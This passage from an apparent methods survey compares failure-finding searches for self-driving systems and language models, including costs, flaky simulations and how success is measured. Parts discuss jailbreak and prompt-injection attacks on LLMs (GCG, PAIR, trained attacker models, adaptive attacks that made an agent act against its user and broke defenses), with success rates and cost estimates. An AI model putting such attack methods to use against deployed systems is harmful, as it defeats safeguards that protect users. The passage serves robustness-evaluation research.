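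The evidence is unsettled, and two comparisons on Vicuna-13B reached opposite results. Chao and colleagues found PAIR more successful than GCG, but Boreiko and colleagues found the reverse, with success rates of 19% for PAIR and 70% for GCG. Both teams used Mixtral as PAIR's attacker, but Boreiko and colleagues gave the target a safety-focused system prompt, which may have hurt PAIR's fluent requests more than GCG's strings. Differences in the requests and judges may also explain some of the gap.

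### Properties and methods

In the table below, "controlled" means that researchers compared methods or scores on the same system with the same or similar budgets. None of these experiments changed only the type of input, so the explanation of why driving and text differ as fields is still an inference, even where there is good evidence for a single property.

| Property | Favors when present | Favors when absent | Evidence |
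|---|---|---|---|
| Usable gradient | Gradient descent, GCG | CMA-ES, Bayesian optimization, attacker models | Controlled for driving; conflicting for text |
| Few parameters | Bayesian optimization | Local regions, gradients, a shorter list of parameters | Controlled on simulated control systems |
| Nearby inputs score alike | Surrogates | CMA-ES, exact trials | Controlled for prompt pools; otherwise inference |
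| Costly evaluations, few in parallel | Surrogates, approximate simulations | GCG, best-of-N sampling, reinforcement learning | Controlled for frame rates; inference for parallelism |
| Step-by-step decisions with visible results | Tree search, reinforcement learning | Optimizers over fixed lists, whole-prompt search | Controlled for tree search against random simulation |
| Graded score that covers the failure | Any guided search | Random sampling, learned proposals | Controlled for GCG with two scores |
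| Learned proposal distribution | Attacker models, guided traffic models | Token swaps, uniform sampling | Mostly inference; comparisons conflict |

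## Measuring search efficiency

Comparing search methods at equal budgets requires a unit for the budget and a definition of success. Driving and text studies use different units, and studies within each field define success differently. Changing the unit or the definition can change which method looks best.

### What each unit leaves out

| Unit of cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Simulator step | The length of the time step, the work of rendering sensor images |
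| Simulation | The length of the scenario, the computing time per step |
| Target query | The length of the prompt and reply, the work of the attacker and judge |
| Token | The size of the model |
| Arithmetic operation | Waiting time, memory limits, how fully the hardware is in use |

The crosswalk study counted simulator steps, so halving the time step would double the number of steps reported for the same five seconds of traffic. Queries also vary in size, from one pass over 50 tokens to an AI agent's work on a long task with many tool calls. None of these units includes the hours people spend connecting a simulator, designing a score or writing an attacker's instructions.

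### Two searches in hours and dollars

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, gave each driving search four hours on a cloud machine with four processor cores and an Nvidia T4 graphics card. At an assumed rent of $1 an hour, one search costs $4. On a straight route, random testing found 6.2 violations per search on average, so each violation took about 39 minutes and cost about $0.65. The study's first comparison ran three methods on three routes, with 20 searches for each combination, for a total of 720 hours, or $720.

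For text, a standard GCG search with 256,000 evaluations on a model with seven billion parameters takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, assuming 50 tokens per evaluation and two operations per parameter per token. A graphics processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in 30 minutes, which costs about $1 at an assumed $2 an hour. Zou and colleagues reported a 57% success rate for exact strings on Llama-2-7B-Chat, so each string found would cost about $1.75.

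The prices and the processor speed are round assumptions, and the dollar figures scale directly with them. Even so, the conversion shows that the raw counts are of little use for comparing fields. On comparable hardware, rendering one driving scene for Seyam and colleagues' study, at 1.4 GPU-hours, would take almost as long as three complete GCG searches.

Testers who pay for queries to a commercial model have to count tokens. Nasr and colleagues ran a genetic search, in which a language model wrote the mutations, for up to 800 queries per scenario. If each query used 20,000 tokens across the target, attacker and judge, at an average of $2 per million tokens, it would cost 4 cents, and the full budget would cost $32. The median successful search took 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defense, which would cost $0.52 to $4.40.

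Those medians exclude failed searches. Where the median was 110 queries, the search failed on 29% of scenarios after using all 800 queries on each. If successful searches also averaged about 110 queries, each success takes about 437 queries once failed searches are included, which costs roughly $17.

### Efficiency for different goals

A tester may want to find a first failure quickly, or to find the most severe failure, the one most likely to occur in real use, or as many distinct failures as possible. Suppose searchers A and B each run ten cut-in simulations. A causes crashes on run 2 and on seven later runs, all because the automated car brakes too late after a very close cut-in. B causes crashes on runs 5, 7 and 9, each with a different cause.

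| Goal | Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | Runs until the first crash | 2 | 5 | A |
| Most severe failure | Highest impact speed | 14 m/s | 9 m/s | A |
| Most likely failure | Frequency of the most common crash scenario | 1 in 10 million cut-ins | 1 in 200,000 cut-ins | B |
| Distinct failures | Number of causes | 1 | 3 | B |

A also finds more crashes, eight to three, so it would score higher on a measure like BEACON's violation rate, although B reveals two more faults.

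A search for a first failure can stop as soon as it finds one. A search for the worst failure, the most likely failure or many distinct failures needs a fixed budget, because the tester can't tell whether a worse, likelier or new one remains. Counting distinct failures also requires a rule for when two failures are the same. A rule that makes finer distinctions raises the count for most methods, though not necessarily by the same factor.

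### Genetic, pairwise and random testing

Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, found a reversal of this kind on two prototypes of an automatic emergency braking system. Combinatorial testing doesn't use a score. Its pairwise form builds a list of tests that includes every combination of values for any two parameters at least once. For three on-off parameters, four of the eight possible tests are enough, namely 000, 011, 101 and 110.

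For the braking systems, Klück and colleagues compared the pairwise list of 978 tests with ten sets of random tests and ten sets from a genetic search, all of roughly the same size. The genetic search favored scenarios with a short time to collision. The researchers sorted crashes into five types by what the car hit and where. The table shows averages per set.

| System | Measure | Genetic search | Random | Pairwise |
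|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prototype | Failing tests | 198 | 39 | 36 |
| First prototype | Crash types found | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Second prototype | Failing tests | 397 | 34 | 77 |
| Second prototype | Crash types found | 3.4 | 3.1 | 5 |

The genetic search found by far the most failing tests, but the pairwise list found more types of crash. Klück and colleagues explain that the genetic search concentrated on the crashes that were easy to cause. The genetic search covered about 75% of all pairs of parameter values, slightly less than random testing's 80%.

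The genetic algorithm made little difference to finding a first failure. About 4% of random tests failed, and each genetic search began with 40 largely random tests, so the chance that a failure had turned up before the algorithm made any choice was roughly 75% to 80%.

The pairwise result for the first prototype is weak evidence because it comes from a single list and three of the ten genetic sets also found at least four types. The difference is clearer for the second prototype, where the pairwise list found all five types and none of the 20 genetic and random sets did. However, one of the five types appeared in only one of the pairwise tests.

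A larger list that covered every combination of three values found all five types on both prototypes. It needed 21,418 tests, about twice as many as all ten genetic sets combined.

### A replication of reinforcement learning against random testing

Giamattei and colleagues repeated an earlier study in which MORLOT, a reinforcement learning method, had beaten random testing. MORLOT changes the weather, the light, and the movements of another car and a pedestrian while the driving system TransFuser follows a route in the CARLA simulator. The goal is to find violations of six requirements, such as staying in lane and avoiding collisions.

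By default, the original code ran random testing without the simulator's collision sensors, so it counted a collision only if the calculated distance between two objects fell to zero. In many collisions, that distance stayed slightly above zero. MORLOT's runs did not have this problem, because the code set the distance to the collision threshold whenever a sensor registered a collision. The table shows average violations per four-hour search.

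| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, without sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

Random testing did as well as MORLOT when the sensors were on. The apparent benefit of reinforcement learning had come from how the code counted failures.

MORLOT stored what it learned in a table with one row for each exact combination of 19 measurements. The same combination almost never occurred twice, so MORLOT could rarely use what it had stored. It also used much of its time searching for collisions with static objects, which none of the searches produced.

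Giamattei and colleagues then tried DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network and so can generalize between similar situations. They limited the goal to collisions with the car ahead. DQN caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but significantly fewer on the left-turn route. Its reward rose as the cars got closer, and on the left turn it learned to bring them close without a collision.

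Many of the failures in these counts were alike. Most often, the car ahead hit an obstacle and stopped partly in the tested car's lane. DQN learned to steer into the obstacles, so doubling the number of violations may have revealed few new faults.

### When a trained attacker pays

Let T be the cost of training an attacker, a the cost of finding a failure for one new goal without training, and b the cost with the trained attacker. For n goals, the totals are na and T + nb. Training costs less overall when

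n > T / (a − b).

If every attempt costs the same, we can count all costs in attempts. An attacker that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, so with success rates of p₀ before training and p₁ afterwards, the condition becomes

n > T / (1/p₀ − 1/p₁).

Tava's experiment with a frozen defender used 24 iterations, each with 16 attacks on each of 96 requests, or 36,864 attacks in all. Training raised the success rate from 4% to 67%, which reduces the average number of attempts per success from 25 to about 1.5. If the attacker did equally well on new requests, the attempts saved would equal those used in training after about 1,570 requests. The success rate had already reached 61% after 12 iterations, and stopping there would have halved the number of requests needed to about 790.

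Against a more robust target, training can take fewer goals to save as many attempts as it used. If training raised the success rate from 0.1% to 5%, each new goal would take 980 fewer attempts, and 38 goals would be enough to make up for the same amount of training. In practice, training would probably take more attempts, because most groups of early attempts would contain no success to learn from.

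Training breaks even much later when the skill transfers poorly to new goals. Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker raised its success rate on unseen goals from 20.9% to 29.4%, which saves only about 1.4 attempts per success. If its training run were as large as Tava's, it would break even after about 27,000 goals.

These estimates leave out the computation for updating the attacker, and including it would delay the break-even point. They also treat all requests as equally difficult. An untrained attacker may need thousands of attempts on the hardest requests, so training could break even sooner if it helps with those.

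Measured efficiency also depends on the tester's goal. To find one failure for each of the 96 training requests, an untrained attacker would need about 2,400 attempts, a fifteenth of the number used in training. A tester who counts every successful attack would reach a different conclusion, because training produces thousands of successes, although they become more alike. Similarly, DQN chose mostly random actions for its first 50 minutes and found violations at the same rate as random testing, so its exploration took no simulation time away from finding failures.

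### Repeated runs

A single simulation may not show whether a scenario fails. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin reran benchmark scenarios in CARLA without changing the scenario or the driving system, and the result differed between runs in 43.6% of them. In the simpler simulator MetaDrive, this happened in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible causes, including the physics engine, floating-point rounding and communication delays.

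A search that keeps the best scores also keeps lucky results. Suppose 100 scenarios all have a true average miss distance of 3 metres, and single runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If each is run once, the lowest result will be about 0.5 metres on average. A rerun of that scenario will give about 3 metres, so a search that builds on it is selecting for random variation. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) warns that a search may evolve unreliable tests if it runs each one on only one simulator.

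Averaging m runs divides the standard deviation by √m, so halving the noise takes four times as many simulations. Running every scenario once and rerunning only the most promising saves computation. For 500 scenarios, ten runs each would take 5,000 simulations, but one run each plus nine more for the best 20 would take 680. This shortcut can miss a scenario that fails in a tenth of its runs, because its first run will usually pass.

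Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how many failures a search misses when it runs each test only once. Across five combinations of simulator and driving system, 1% to 74% of tests switched between pass and fail when rerun. A random search that reran each test and kept its worst result found 12 to 888 more failures than one that ran each test once. Some of this gain comes simply from running each test more times, since a scenario that fails one time in ten has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. To show that reruns are efficient, a study would have to give the single-run search the same number of simulations to use on new scenarios.

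Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognize unreliable tests from a single run. On three setups, the classifiers' F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 82% to 96%. A tester could use such a classifier to decide which tests to repeat.

Two success rates for language models may not be comparable if one method gets more replies per request than the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that reported 89% success for a method that varies a model's sampling settings and 31% for GCG. The first method was allowed 392 replies per request, while GCG was allowed only one.

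Like Nguyen and colleagues, Chouldechova and colleagues tested unmodified requests. They sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a very high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a failure. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. The 83% rate is so high partly because many of the requests were harmless, and the earlier study had reported 31% success from one reply per unmodified request. The attacks still have little room to show an advantage on this set.

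The randomness setting can change the success rate over repeated replies even when the average success rate for a single reply stays the same. Suppose one request works 40% of the time and another never does. The average for a single reply is 20%, and trying each request 49 times will succeed on only one of them. If both work 20% of the time, the average is still 20%, but 49 tries each will almost certainly succeed on both. Chouldechova and colleagues found this pattern on Llama 2, where greater randomness raised more requests above a success rate of zero.

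Sampling more replies to the same request also increases the chance that a judge will wrongly flag at least one. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies, and its errors are independent, a request that never causes a failure has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 replies.

### Automated search and human attackers

Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with people on 29 selected scenarios, in which the attacker had to make an AI agent act against its user's wishes. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios. The more than 500 people, who took part through a competition, collectively succeeded in all of them.

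The collective human result includes many independent attempts, while the search ran only once per scenario. Its results varied considerably between runs, so several restarts would probably have raised its success rate. Among the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Participants' effort also varied by scenario. The comparison shows that the search missed failures that people could find, but not whether it would do better or worse than a typical tester with equal resources. GPT-Red later outperformed human attackers in other scenarios, which suggests that the answer also depends on which automated attacker is used.

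The wider study does not rank automated methods either, because Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each defense. They consider gradient methods unreliable for text, but they used one against only one defense, where it succeeded in 96% of cases, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. Their judgment must therefore rest on other evidence.

### What a failed search shows

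If N independent random tests all pass, the tester can put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the failure rate is p, the chance of N passes is (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls below 5% when p is greater than about 3/N, so 978 passes would rule out failure rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

An upper limit on the failure rate applies only to the distribution that produced the tests. On the second braking prototype, 9,780 random tests never caused a frontal collision with the second pedestrian, which implies a rate below about 0.03%. Yet 286 (1.3%) of the 21,418 tests in the larger combinatorial list caused one. The two methods used the same parameters and constraints but combined the values in different proportions.

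A guided search gives no comparable limit, because each test depends on the earlier results. Klück and colleagues call the outcome "unspecified" when such a search finds no failure. The system may be safe, or the search may have been guided by a poor score, had too small a budget or started in an unlucky place. If the simulator gives consistent results, a pairwise list without failures shows only that no pair of listed values is enough on its own to cause a failure.

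Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Those rates came from fixed sets of known attacks or from searches that did not adapt to the defense. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can't prove a defense robust, and the most evaluators can do is try hard to break it and fail.

A tester can make a failed search more informative by running the same search on a system with a known weakness. The search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 75% of scenarios against GPT-5 Mini with no added defense. Because it failed in the other 25%, a failure against a defended version of that model may not be due to the defense.
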